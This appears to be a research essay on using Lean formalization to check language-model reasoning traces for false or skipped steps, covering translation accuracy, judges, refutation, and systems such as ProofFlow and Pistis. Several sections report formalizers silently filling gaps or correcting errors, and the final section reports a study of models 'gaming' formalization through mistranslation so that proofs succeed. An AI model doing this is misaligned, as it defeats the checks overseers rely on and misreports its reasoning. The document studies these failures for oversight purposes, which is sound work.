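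A statement that compiles can still mistranslate the original step. GPT-4o-mini compared the statements with the original steps and rated 80.9% as well aligned and 5,733 (18.6%) as poor, which is almost the same as the number of failed proofs. If the poor translations and the failed proofs were the same statements, bad translation could explain nearly all the failures. If the two groups did not overlap, almost a quarter of the proved statements would be poor translations, and their proofs would provide little evidence about the steps in the trace.

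A step's verdict is only weakly related to whether the final answer is right. Of the steps that the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40.4% (about 2,340) of the 5,792 steps where the proof failed. These figures imply a rate of about 53.6% for all steps with a Lean statement. Seeing one step pass should therefore raise an overseer's estimate that the answer is right only from 53.6% to 56.7%, while seeing one fail should lower it to 40.4%.

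By the same numbers, about 24% of the steps with a Lean statement failed in solutions with wrong answers, compared with about 14% in solutions with right answers.

Even with a perfect checker, a pass would reveal little about whether the answer is right, since a wrong solution can contain many sound steps and a single mistake. The failures are more troubling, because two in five of them here occur in solutions with right answers. A real error usually leads to a wrong answer, though the previous section described many exceptions, so a good checker should produce relatively few such failures. Many of them probably have nothing to do with errors in the trace.

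### What a failed proof can mean

A proof attempt can fail because the step is false, as in Version B. It can also fail for three other common reasons, even when the model that wrote the trace made no mistake.

The translation may have changed the claim. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1 − 2 + 3, which equals 2. If the formalizer declares the numbers to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative, Isabelle evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and the total as 3, so a correct step becomes a false theorem.

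The formal statement may be missing a premise. One problem used by Cornish and colleagues concerns the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1. The roots satisfy abc = 1, and the step correctly claims that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald, one of the formalizers in the study, kept the condition abc = 1 but left out that a, b and c are roots of the polynomial. The resulting theorem is false, because 1, −1 and −1 also multiply to 1, but their cubes add up to −1.

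The prover may also fail because it is too weak or runs out of attempts, though this has become less likely since 2024. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model directs several provers and revises the plan when they get stuck. Running on Claude Opus 5, it proved 669 of the 672 formal statements in PutnamBench and showed that two others were false. A prover that strong should seldom fail on a single true step from a school or undergraduate solution, so when it does fail, the overseer has better reason to suspect the step or its translation.

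People who verify computer programs have the same difficulty. *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) gives three reasons a proof can fail. The program may be incorrect, the annotations (conditions the programmer writes for the verifier) may be incomplete, or the prover may be incomplete. These correspond closely to a false step, a missing premise and a weak prover. When the original is in ordinary language, errors in translation can also make the proof fail.

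### Trying to prove the opposite

Safe stops when the prover runs out of attempts. HERMES and FaithformBench also try to prove the negation of the statement, which gives three possible results for a statement that compiles: proved, refuted or undecided. For Version B, the negation has a short proof:

```lean
theorem step3_B_refuted :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℤ, (6 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n → (4 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n := by
  intro h
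  exact absurd (h 2 (by norm_num)) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all". The proof assumes that the claim holds for every integer and applies it to n = 2, where the expression is 30. This contradicts the assumption, since 6 divides 30 but 4 does not. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic.

The checker has to negate the whole statement, including "for all". The negation of Version B's claim is that 4 does not divide n⁵ − n for at least one integer that satisfies the premise. A checker could not prove the stronger claim that 4 never divides n⁵ − n, because at n = 0 the expression is 0, which is divisible by 4.

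A refutation rules out a weak prover as the explanation, but it leaves the other three:

| Reason the proof failed | Example | Can a prover refute the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| False step | Version B | Yes, if it finds a counterexample |
| Changed claim | 1 − 2 + 3 in natural numbers | Often |
| Missing premise | Herald's theorem about a, b and c | Often |
| Weak prover | A true statement with a difficult proof | No |

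Herald's theorem shows why a refutation alone is not enough to reject a step. The prover refuted the theorem with the numbers 1, −1 and −1, and Lean confirmed the refutation, but the original step was sound. An overseer can usually locate the error by comparing the counterexample with the problem. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 are not roots of x³ + 3x − 1, which shows that the formalizer dropped the condition that they must be. In Version B, n = 2 satisfies every condition in the problem, so the error is in the trace.

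Even carefully prepared material can contain mistranslations. The system in *Maestro* refuted as many as six statements in FATE-X, a benchmark of 100 advanced algebra problems in Lean. The benchmark's statements are meant to be true theorems, so the refuted ones were most likely written incorrectly.

A step may be false even if the checker has neither proved nor refuted it. A program-verification tool described in *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) attributes a failed proof to the prover's limitations only after it has explored every path through the program and found no counterexample. A mathematical checker usually cannot draw the same conclusion, because a search through all the integers can never finish.

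The extra attempt to disprove a claim does not always find anything. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a system that breaks a proof about software into smaller claims and tries to disprove each one. On its benchmarks, this caught no false claims that the other checks had missed. The paper suggests that the model rarely proposed trivially false claims, or that the other checks were sufficient. The method should catch more in traces that contain actual mistakes.

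The provers in Li and colleagues' system report which additional facts they would need to finish a proof. If a prover reports that the target cannot be proved without a particular fact, the system tries to derive that fact from the existing premises. If it succeeds, it rejects the prover's claim and continues the proof. This makes sense when the goal is to prove a theorem, but a checker that looks for skipped steps should keep the list of facts the prover had to add, because some of them may be steps missing from the trace.

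## How accurately can a model translate mathematics into a formal language?

A mistranslated step can mislead an overseer in two ways. The translation can turn a sound step into a false theorem, as Herald did with the problem about three roots, and the checker then raises a false alarm. It can also turn a false step into a true theorem, so that the checker misses the mistake. Compiling the translated statement doesn't reveal either error.

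### Statements that compile and are still wrong

Suppose the model in Version B had written the subtraction the other way round, claiming that 4 divides n − n⁵ for every integer n. This is also false, because for n = 2 the expression is 2 − 32 = −30. Here are two possible translations:

```lean
theorem stepB_int (n : ℤ) : (4 : ℤ) ∣ n - n ^ 5 := by
  sorry

theorem stepB_nat (n : ℕ) : 4 ∣ n - n ^ 5 := by
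  sorry
```

Lean compiles both statements. The first matches the claim and is false. The second declares n as a natural number (ℕ) instead of an integer, and in Lean, as in Isabelle, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Since n⁵ is never smaller than n, the expression n − n⁵ is always 0, which is divisible by 4. The second statement is therefore true and no longer exposes the model's mistake. With the original order, n⁵ − n, the mistake would still be detectable despite the wrong type, because n = 2 gives 30, which is not divisible by 4.

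*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found subtler cases in models' translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. One case involves the statement that a nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the Lean version left this out. Mathlib assigns every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the formal statement but doesn't contain the identity.

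Another theorem required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version introduced an arbitrary loop but never used it, so the condition always held.

### What each measure of accuracy misses

The easiest measure to compute is the share of translations that compile. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a stricter test, which a translation passes only if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each give it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. When GPT-5.2 translated the textbook statements without tools, 54 compiled and 45 passed the stricter test. When it could run Lean and revise its work, 203 compiled but only 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

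Compiler errors help a model write something Lean will accept, but that isn't always what the textbook states. Safe's retries may have the same problem. A long series of repairs is a warning sign, because in Zhang and colleagues' runs with compiler feedback, acceptance fell from 82.9% after one or two steps to 11.5% after 19 to 24.

A second measure is whether Lean can prove the translation equivalent to a reference statement that people have written or checked. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called BEq, in which Lean must derive the reference from the translation and the translation from the reference. The proof search is limited, and each derivation must use the statement it assumes. Without these limits the test would mean little, because any two true theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones such as 2 + 2 = 4 and the infinity of primes.

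The limits also make BEq reject correct translations. Version A's claim can become a statement about `ZMod 5` or one about divisibility of integers, and a short search may not prove the two equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried BEq on 183 pairs of accepted translations, where an expert had confirmed at least one translation in each pair. BEq certified 113 pairs (62%), but only 49% of the pairs whose translations differed in form. Experts agree with about 96% of the judges' acceptances, so most of the pairs BEq didn't certify are probably equivalent too. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) makes the same criticism of BEq and reports that its own set of implication checks agrees with experts 98.8% of the time. BEq also needs a reference translation, which an overseer doesn't have for a new trace.

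A model can judge translations without a reference translation. In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one such judge, gpt-oss-120b, with human experts on 200 translations. The model agreed with the experts on 89% of them, but about one in eight of the translations it accepted was wrong.

The choice of measure can change a system's score enormously. StepFun-Formalizer-32B, which Wu and colleagues released in August 2025, has scores on the same three test sets under both methods:

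| Test set | BEq, one try | BEq, best of 16 tries | Model judge, best of 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite (425 problems) | 40.5% | 59.3% | 85.9% |
| ProverBench (174) | 26.7% | 38.5% | 64.9% |
| CombiBench (100) | 6.9% | 14.0% | 32.0% |

The judge's scores are 18 to 27 points higher even though the model had half as many tries. BEq probably rejects many good translations here, and the judge probably accepts some bad ones, so the true figures should lie between the two sets of scores.

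Human experts set the standard for the other measures, but they are slow and don't always agree. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues note in *Conjecturing* (2025) that a skilled person can need more than eight hours to formalize one IMO problem. When three experts independently reviewed 59 translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 76–91% of the translations. The two-judge test matched the experts' majority verdict on 91.5%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. In a separate audit, most of the experts missed two errors that Lean later confirmed, one of them a dropped hypothesis.

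### Results from 2026

Pu and colleagues tested many formalizers in August 2026, including their own small model, MathForm-8B. A model succeeded on a problem if at least one of its eight translations both compiled and passed the gpt-oss-120b judge.

| Test set | Material | MathForm-8B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | High-school to undergraduate problems | 95.1% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
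| ProverBench | High-school to undergraduate problems | 94.8% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| CombiBench | Combinatorics, from textbook exercises to the IMO | 47.0% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| FATE-M | Algebra exercises from textbooks | 97.3% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| FATE-H | Harder algebra | 63.0% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| FATE-X | Algebra beyond PhD qualifying exams | 37.0% | 33.0% | 48.0% |

Competition problems look nearly solved by this measure, but advanced algebra clearly isn't. However, counting the best of eight tries overstates how well a checker would do if it translated each step only once. When two experts judged one randomly chosen try per problem, MathForm-8B scored 76.7% on FATE-M and 42.0% on FATE-H.

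Scores also depend on whether the formalizer has to solve the problem. A formal version of "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" must include the answer. Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 such problems, and its translations correctly included the answer 78.8% of the time when the prompt supplied it and 26.7% when it didn't. A checker has the easier task, because the trace supplies the answer. It must still translate the whole question, since a proof that 0 is a root doesn't show that the model found every root.

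The best one-try results for university-level statements are from October 2026, when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on their textbook statements, without tools. 94.3% of Astra's translations and 96.0% of Opus's compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own one-try translations.

Most of the remaining rejections were probably the judge's mistakes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 and attributed only four to translation errors and the rest to the judge, defective textbook statements or both. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 graded the two models' translations differently, Lean proved the translations equivalent.

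This is what one should expect when a fallible judge assesses good translations. If a fraction e of the translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction f of the right ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones, the share of flagged translations that are actually wrong depends on how often the formalizer makes mistakes. This share is 79% when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. A judge that helps with a weak formalizer may therefore mostly flag correct translations from a strong one.

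If every rejected translation except those four was sound, Astra's accuracy would be about 94% and Opus's about 95%. These figures are probably somewhat too high. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the same review procedure missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

### Changes of wording

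The same claim might appear in a trace as "5 divides n⁵ − n", "n⁵ ≡ n modulo 5", or "n⁵ and n leave the same remainder on division by 5". A formalizer may use a different Mathlib definition for each wording, and could make different mistakes with each.

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle this kind of change. Their benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, and experts rewrote 30 of them to look different while requiring the same reasoning. One problem describes a triangle as the set of weighted averages of three points, and the rewrite describes it as the smallest convex set containing those points. Most models solved the original problems substantially more often than the rewritten ones.

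MathAdv's scores count finished Lean proofs, so the drop may come from proving as well as from translation. For the same reason, GPT-5.4's score of 10.6% on the benchmark doesn't mean that it mistranslates nine statements in ten. Either cause of the drop would make the verdict an overseer gets on a step depend partly on how the model phrased it.

Small changes to the system can also greatly change which translations are accepted while barely moving the overall score. When Zhang and colleagues gave a search tool to a GPT-5.2 agent that had compiler feedback, 30 statements went from rejected to accepted and 25 went from accepted to rejected.

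### Research mathematics

Research mathematics often uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't contain. Yuan and colleagues left 23 of their problems out of the Lean part of the benchmark for this reason. Some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry, for example, need definitions that nobody has added yet.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that supplies the missing definitions itself. Theo runs a team of AI agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For each new concept, the agents write a definition and then try to prove well-known facts about it, much as programmers test code on cases with known results. If the agents can't prove one of these facts, the definition may be wrong.

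Theo then compares each formal statement with the original using four checks, two on the Lean code and two on an English translation of it. Human experts reviewed the final statements.

The researchers used Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers. Five had appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and the other two were 2026 manuscripts from OpenAI. One of these disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and the other proves the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. Theo's formalization of the unit-distance proof has 14,831 lines of Lean, compared with about 33,000 in an independent formalization by another system. Its formalization of the cycle double cover proof has 5,713 lines.

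Two of the seven formalizations depend only on Lean's standard axioms. The other five each assume one to three further results. In one case, Theo had to assume a result because it found a gap in a proof from a STOC paper. A lemma in the paper is false as stated, and Lean confirmed a counterexample. The theorem may still be true, so Theo assumed the bound that the faulty argument was meant to establish and proved the rest.

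This is the kind of result an overseer would want from a checker, but it took a great deal of computation. At standard prices per token, the seven papers would have cost $13,681, or between $438 and $4,527 each. (The researchers actually paid about $1,200, because they used flat-rate subscriptions.)

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., November 2026) measured the effect of effort on a larger scale, using 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Experts wrote the formal statements, so the benchmark tests proving and building supporting theory, but not translating statements. With a budget of up to $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks (82%).

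Arnal and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single attempt at 230 of the tasks, without tools or revision. It solved 2.6% of them, compared with 70.9% when it could work with Lean and keep trying. Proving an advanced theorem is much harder than stating one step of a trace, so these rates don't apply to a checker. But the gap shows that a model's success at formalization with Lean and repeated attempts is a poor guide to how it would do in a single attempt without tools.

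### One chosen proof or every trace?

Checking a model's reasoning for skipped steps requires an accurate translation of every step, whereas a team that formalizes a theorem has to compare only the final statement, its definitions and any added axioms with the original. The team's intermediate lemmas can differ from the paper's as long as Lean accepts the complete proof.

The team also expects the theorem to be true, so it can keep trying until Lean accepts a proof. But a step in a model's reasoning may be false, and a checker that keeps revising its translation until a proof passes may remove the error it was meant to find.

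A model may also formalize a result successfully without relying much on the written argument. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on all their tasks with and without the textbook passages, which included the informal proofs. It solved 204 tasks with the passages and 200 without them. In some of the runs without the passages, it found shorter proofs that suited Lean better.

Even the scoring can put a checker at a disadvantage. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research, uses a judge that gives 1 point for an equivalent statement with a full proof and half a point if the proof contains a placeholder. This makes sense if the aim is a finished proof, but a checker would lose half a point for leaving `sorry` in Version A.

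### How errors add up over a trace

If a formalizer translates each step correctly with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, it translates all k steps of a trace correctly with probability pᵏ. At 95% accuracy per step, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of translating a 20-step trace without error.

The next table uses several values of p. The solutions in FaithformBench average about 11 checkable steps, so the table includes that length.

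| Accuracy per step | 11 steps, no error | 20 steps, no error | 50 steps, no error | Expected errors in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.7% (MathForm-8B on FATE-M, one try, expert judgment) | 5% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 4.7 |
| 83.3% (GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, accepted by GPT-5.2) | 13% | 3% | 0.01% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 57% | 36% | 8% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 0.02 |

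To translate 90% of 20-step traces without error, a formalizer would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Translation errors are unlikely to be independent. A formalizer that misreads a definition at the start of a trace may get every later step wrong, while an easy trace may contain no errors. This clustering leaves more traces free of errors than the formula predicts. If the errors fell in as few traces as possible, 95% of traces would have none. But the expected number of errors is the same whether or not they are independent. At 95% accuracy, a 20-step trace contains one mistranslated step on average. If the model skipped one step, the overseer would face about as many translation errors as skipped steps, although some of those errors would lead to a pass instead of a flag.

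It is also unclear which value of p applies to traces. Most steps are simpler than a textbook theorem, but they depend on earlier lines, and a formalizer can drop a premise. Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized formalizers on single steps, and only Goedel produced usable Lean for more than 90% of inputs from each of the three harder sources. General-purpose models mostly did better.

Checking translations and redoing the rejected ones should improve accuracy. Pu and colleagues found that library search and up to three rounds of feedback raised gpt-oss-120b's score on FATE-H from 19% to 44%. For a rough estimate at higher accuracy, suppose that 95% of translations are right, that a judge rejects 10% of right translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and that the checker tries again after every rejection. On any attempt, 85.5% of translations are right and accepted, while 0.5% are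 wrong and accepted. About 99.4% of accepted translations are then right, and a 20-step trace has an 89% chance of containing no translation error.

That estimate assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the formalizer's, and that the formalizer is no more likely to fail on a step it has already failed on. Neither assumption is safe, because language models tend to make similar errors, and the formalizer may fail every time on a step that needs an unfamiliar Mathlib definition.

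## Does the translation preserve a gap or fill it in?

The mistranslations described so far are mostly accidents, such as a wrong type or a dropped premise. A formalizer can also depart from the text because the change makes the Lean proof work. Developers typically train formalizers on complete, correct proofs, and some also reward output that Lean accepts. So when the text skips a step, a formalizer that is good at mathematics can fill it in to complete the proof.

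Telling a formalizer to preserve mistakes may not be enough. In *LeanSide*, the system for students sends compiler errors back to its formalizer, which was told to preserve the students' mistakes but silently corrected some small ones. Its Lean text misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%). Its overall accuracy was above 96% because most steps were correct, but it was much less accurate on the incorrect steps, which a checker is meant to find.

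### Deleting the reason and keeping the claim

Gui and colleagues ran the most direct test of gap filling. They took problems and written solutions from miniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems, and from MATH-500. A language model divided each solution into steps and separated each step's reasoning from its outcome. The researchers then deleted one step's reasoning but kept its outcome. They chose only steps whose reasoning was substantive, such as applying a theorem or carrying out a calculation, and whose outcome still made sense on its own. This gave them 129 edited solutions from miniF2F and 192 from MATH-500.

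In one of their examples, the solution notes that (x − 3)² ≥ 0, expands this to x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, and concludes that x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1. After the deletion, only the conclusion is left. A formalizer could translate it in either of these ways:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 10 ≥ 1 := by
  sorry

example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 10 ≥ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 3)]
```

The first translation keeps the gap. In the second, the formalizer restores the reason that the researchers deleted, with `sq_nonneg (x - 3)`, the fact that (x − 3)² is never negative. The tactic `nlinarith` does the remaining algebra. A formalizer could write the same line for the original solution, so the Lean text doesn't show whether the reason came from the solution or from the formalizer.

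A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the outputs. An output kept the gap only if it left the claim unproved or assumed it. Any tactics for the claim counted as filling the gap, even if Lean rejected them. If Gemini couldn't find the claim in the Lean text, it labeled the output unclear.

The researchers tested four small provers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two systems built to translate proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow. The percentages in the two middle columns leave out the unclear outputs.

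| Model | Gap kept, miniF2F | Gap kept, MATH-500 | Unclear (of 321 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 20 of 47 (42.6%) | 43 of 72 (59.7%) | 202 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 15 of 81 (18.5%) | 42 of 111 (37.8%) | 129 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 22 of 88 (25.0%) | 38 of 108 (35.2%) | 125 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 23 of 62 (37.1%) | 34 of 86 (39.5%) | 173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 of 70 (21.4%) | 42 of 115 (36.5%) | 136 |
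| ProofBridge | 11 of 81 (13.6%) | 31 of 112 (27.7%) | 128 |
| ProofFlow | 28 of 98 (28.6%) | 49 of 149 (32.9%) | 74 |

On miniF2F, the models filled the gap in 57.4% to 86.4% of the outputs where the judge could find the claim. The smallest model appears to do best partly because 40 of the 63 gaps it kept are empty proofs, which contain no argument at all. Without those, the share of gaps it kept falls to 12.9% on miniF2F and 39.6% on MATH-500. When empty proofs are excluded for every model, none kept the gap in more than 40% of cases on either collection.

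These percentages still overstate how often the models kept the gap. In 967 of the 2,247 outputs (43%), the judge couldn't find the claim, usually because the model had proved the theorem by another route or with one automatic tactic. An overseer reading such an output would not see the gap either. Across all the outputs, the models kept the gap 18% of the time, or 16% without the empty proofs.

The labels look fairly reliable. The judge had to quote the Lean text behind each decision, and a program changed 64 labels to "unclear" because the quotation didn't appear in the output. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels and another 100 from the experiments with changed numbers and symbols described below, and questioned two of the 150. The researcher could see the judge's evidence, which may have made agreement more likely.

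It is less clear how well the labels predict what a checker would miss. Only 8.5% to 56.2% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and the collection. Many of the outputs that filled a gap would therefore have failed the check, although the overseer would not know whether the missing step was the cause. The labels also don't cover how a model treats unedited steps, so a model that left every claim unproved would score 100%.

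All the specialized models are small, and the prompt asked for Lean that compiles but didn't mention gaps. A newer model with explicit instructions about them might do better, though the experience with students' proofs suggests that such instructions have limits.

### Changing a number or a symbol

Gui and colleagues also changed single numbers and symbols in the solutions. For example, if a solution goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 to x = 7, changing the middle equation to 2x = 16 makes it false. An accurate translation should contain the false equation. The result resembles Version B.

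The five models not built for translating proofs kept such changes in only 6.3% of the outputs where the judge could find the relevant number or symbol. ProofBridge kept them in 41.8% and ProofFlow in 26.1%. One edited solution contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean. Many other outputs contained neither the original nor the edited version. After the researchers changed 49 to 48 in one proof, one model translated the whole proof as the tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic without showing it.

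ProofBridge was the best of the seven at preserving changed numbers and symbols but the worst at leaving deleted steps out. These seem to be different skills, and training a model to translate proofs may teach it to copy what is written without teaching it to leave gaps unfilled.

Most models were much better at preserving a change in the theorem than one in the proof. ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the changed numbers in miniF2F theorems, compared with 39.4% in the proofs. This fits the researchers' explanation that models write whatever proof suits the theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, restoring the original theorem in 73% to 86% of the outputs that could be classified. It may have recognized the problems or worked out the intended statements. If so, a checker built on a strong model could be least reliable on well-known problems.

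### Is it wrong to fill a routine gap?

Gui and colleagues count it as an error when a formalizer fills in a missing step, even if that takes only one tactic. This seems harsh when a mathematician who reads "hence x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1" would also complete the square without complaint. They reply that they deleted only reasoning that the original solution stated explicitly, so the gap is a missing part of the argument and not a detail that writers normally leave out.

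This is only partly convincing. Solutions written for students explain plenty of routine work, such as the inequality. Some of the 867 filled gaps in the experiment are surely acceptable omissions, and a checker that flagged all 867 would raise many false alarms.

But the objection is about which gaps to flag, and a checker can only decide that if the translation still marks where the gaps are. If the formalizer leaves a `sorry` at a gap, a later stage can assess whether the intended reader could supply the missing reasoning, perhaps by measuring how much search a prover needs to close the gap. Once the formalizer has written `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 3)]`, that stage can't tell whether the original text stated the reason or omitted it. The length of the tactic doesn't help much, since in Version A the single word `decide` fills in the entire missing argument.

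The objection is also weak against the results for changed numbers. An overseer would want to know that the trace contained the false equation 2x = 16, even if someone might describe changing it back to 2x = 14 as fixing a typo.

### Restricting what each step can use

ProofFlow, the system from Cabral and colleagues, tries to make the Lean proof follow the written one by controlling which facts each step can use. A language model first turns the theorem and proof into a dependency graph. Its nodes are the theorem's conditions, any definitions, the intermediate claims and the final result. An arrow from one node to another means the written proof uses the first to establish the second. A program rejects graphs with circular arguments or with steps that don't lead to the final result, and the model tries again.

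Next, a formalizer writes each claim as a separate lemma, with `sorry` as its proof. The lemma's only premises are the facts with arrows leading to that claim. A prover then replaces each `sorry` with tactics.

The restriction matters because a prover that can use every earlier fact will often take a shortcut. One written proof shows that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. It sets n = 2k + 1, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1, and then uses the fact that k(k + 1) is even. When the researchers removed the restriction, the prover derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1, without using the expansion it had just proved. The factoring step would have passed even if the expansion had been wrong or missing. With the restriction, the prover must derive the factored form from the expansion, as the written proof does.

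Cabral and colleagues score a translation with n steps as follows:

score = (1/n) × the sum over all steps of (f × c × s)

Here f is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the Lean statement matches the text. The value of c is 1 if the step compiles after the prover has finished with it, and s is 1 if the step depends on the right earlier facts; otherwise each is 0. The three numbers are multiplied, so a step that gets 0 on any of them scores 0.

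On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 with the graph enforced and 0.417 without it. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and translating it one step at a time into tactics, as StepProof does, scored 0.072.

The comparison between the first two numbers is slightly unfair. With the graph enforced, every step automatically gets s = 1, while in the other version a language model judges the dependencies. The automatic credit assumes that the graph is right, but a language model built that too. Even so, this is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the enforced graph also improved the steps in ways that have nothing to do with s:

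| Outcome for a step | Graph enforced | Graph not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Translated well and proved | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Poor translation | 38.9% | 47.0% |
| Good translation, neither proved nor refuted | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Good translation, but refuted | 2.2% | 2.6% |

If the score rose in proportion to the first row, it would go from 0.417 to about 0.52, and that increase would account for most of the gain. A shorter list of premises seems to make formalization easier. Poor translation is still the largest problem by far.

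ProofFlow attributes a failure to the written proof only when it can prove the negation of a step. This test found some errors, including an equation in the benchmark whose left side was three times its right side. But it cannot detect a skipped step like the one in Version A, because the claim there is true and its negation has no proof.

Restricting the premises doesn't help with Version A either. The lemma would say that 5 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n, and `decide` can prove that without the other steps. The restriction keeps a prover from using other parts of the trace, but the prover can still use Mathlib or do the missing calculation itself. The published figures suggest that a step earns credit only once the prover has proved it, so the scoring rewards filling the gap. In the deletion experiment, ProofFlow filled about 70% of the gaps that the judge could classify, although Gui's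 team ran it with smaller models than those in its best configuration.

### Euclid's proofs, sentence by sentence

In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) formalized 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Their system, Pistis, more firmly separates translating an argument from completing it.

In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.8 divides Euclid's proof into pieces and writes a Lean claim for each, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The researchers set five conditions for the finished translation:

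- The pieces, put back together, must reproduce the whole written proof.
- Each piece must make only one claim.
- The Lean version of each claim, and of any reasons the piece gives for it, must have the same meaning as the text.
- The Lean claims must appear in the same order as the written ones.
- If a sentence cites an earlier proposition, the Lean proof must use that proposition before it reaches the sentence's claim.

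Human experts check the second and third conditions, and programs check the others. Once the experts approve the translation, Pistis saves it and blocks the model from changing it. A second stage then proves the claims in order, adding whatever smaller steps Lean needs between them.

For example, in the sixth proposition of Book I, Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. He supposes that sides AB and AC are unequal and writes "Let AB be greater", without mentioning the case in which AC is greater. That case works the same way, and Pistis makes this explicit by proving that the two cases are symmetrical. Lean would also accept a proof of a few lines that compares the triangle with its mirror image, but that proof contains none of Euclid's argument.

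Fourteen reviewers compared Pistis's proofs with those in LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization of Book I, without knowing which system had produced which proof. They rated how closely each proof followed Euclid's text, and Pistis averaged 4.52 out of 5 while LeanEuclid averaged 3.68. These ratings don't measure how many of Euclid's gaps each system would reveal.

Mao and colleagues argue that a completely accurate formal proof is impossible when the original has gaps. A formal proof must fill those gaps to be valid. This is an obstacle for a team that wants finished proofs, but an overseer looking for skipped steps doesn't need a finished proof, and might learn more from the first-stage file, with its `sorry` placeholders, than from the completed one.

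Pistis also records some of the gaps before it fills them. When a sentence has the form "since P, Q", a program tries six automatic tactics to check whether P already follows from what came before. If all six fail, the program marks a gap, and the second stage tries to close it. The program marked 33 of the 311 such reasons in the three books as gaps. The researchers also found two wrong citations in the English edition. In one of them, a proof cuts a line in half but cites a proposition about cutting an angle in half.

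The other 17 gaps, all in Book III, were found when the second stage couldn't prove a step and the experts agreed that the fault was in Euclid's proof. Proposition 35 is about two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid covers the cases where both or neither pass through the center, but not the case where only one does.

An overseer would want to find a skipped case like this one. But Pistis found it because its proof search got stuck, and a stronger prover might have supplied the missing case without anyone noticing, as `decide` does in Version A. The check on reasons wouldn't catch Version A either, because "checking residues mod 5" describes work rather than a fact that the claim depends on. The paper doesn't estimate how many gaps Pistis missed, and human experts must approve every translation.

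### When the prover changes the problem

Separating the formalizer from the prover stops the formalizer from filling a gap while it translates, but it can cause a problem elsewhere. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with 303 logic problems. Each gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, and some also allow "uncertain" as an answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion.

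The researchers looked for what they call gaming, translation errors that let a proof succeed when it would fail with an accurate translation. They found little evidence of it when one model did both the translation and the proof in a single pass. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models usually reported failure if they couldn't prove it from an accurate translation. When they could choose which answer to prove, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct.

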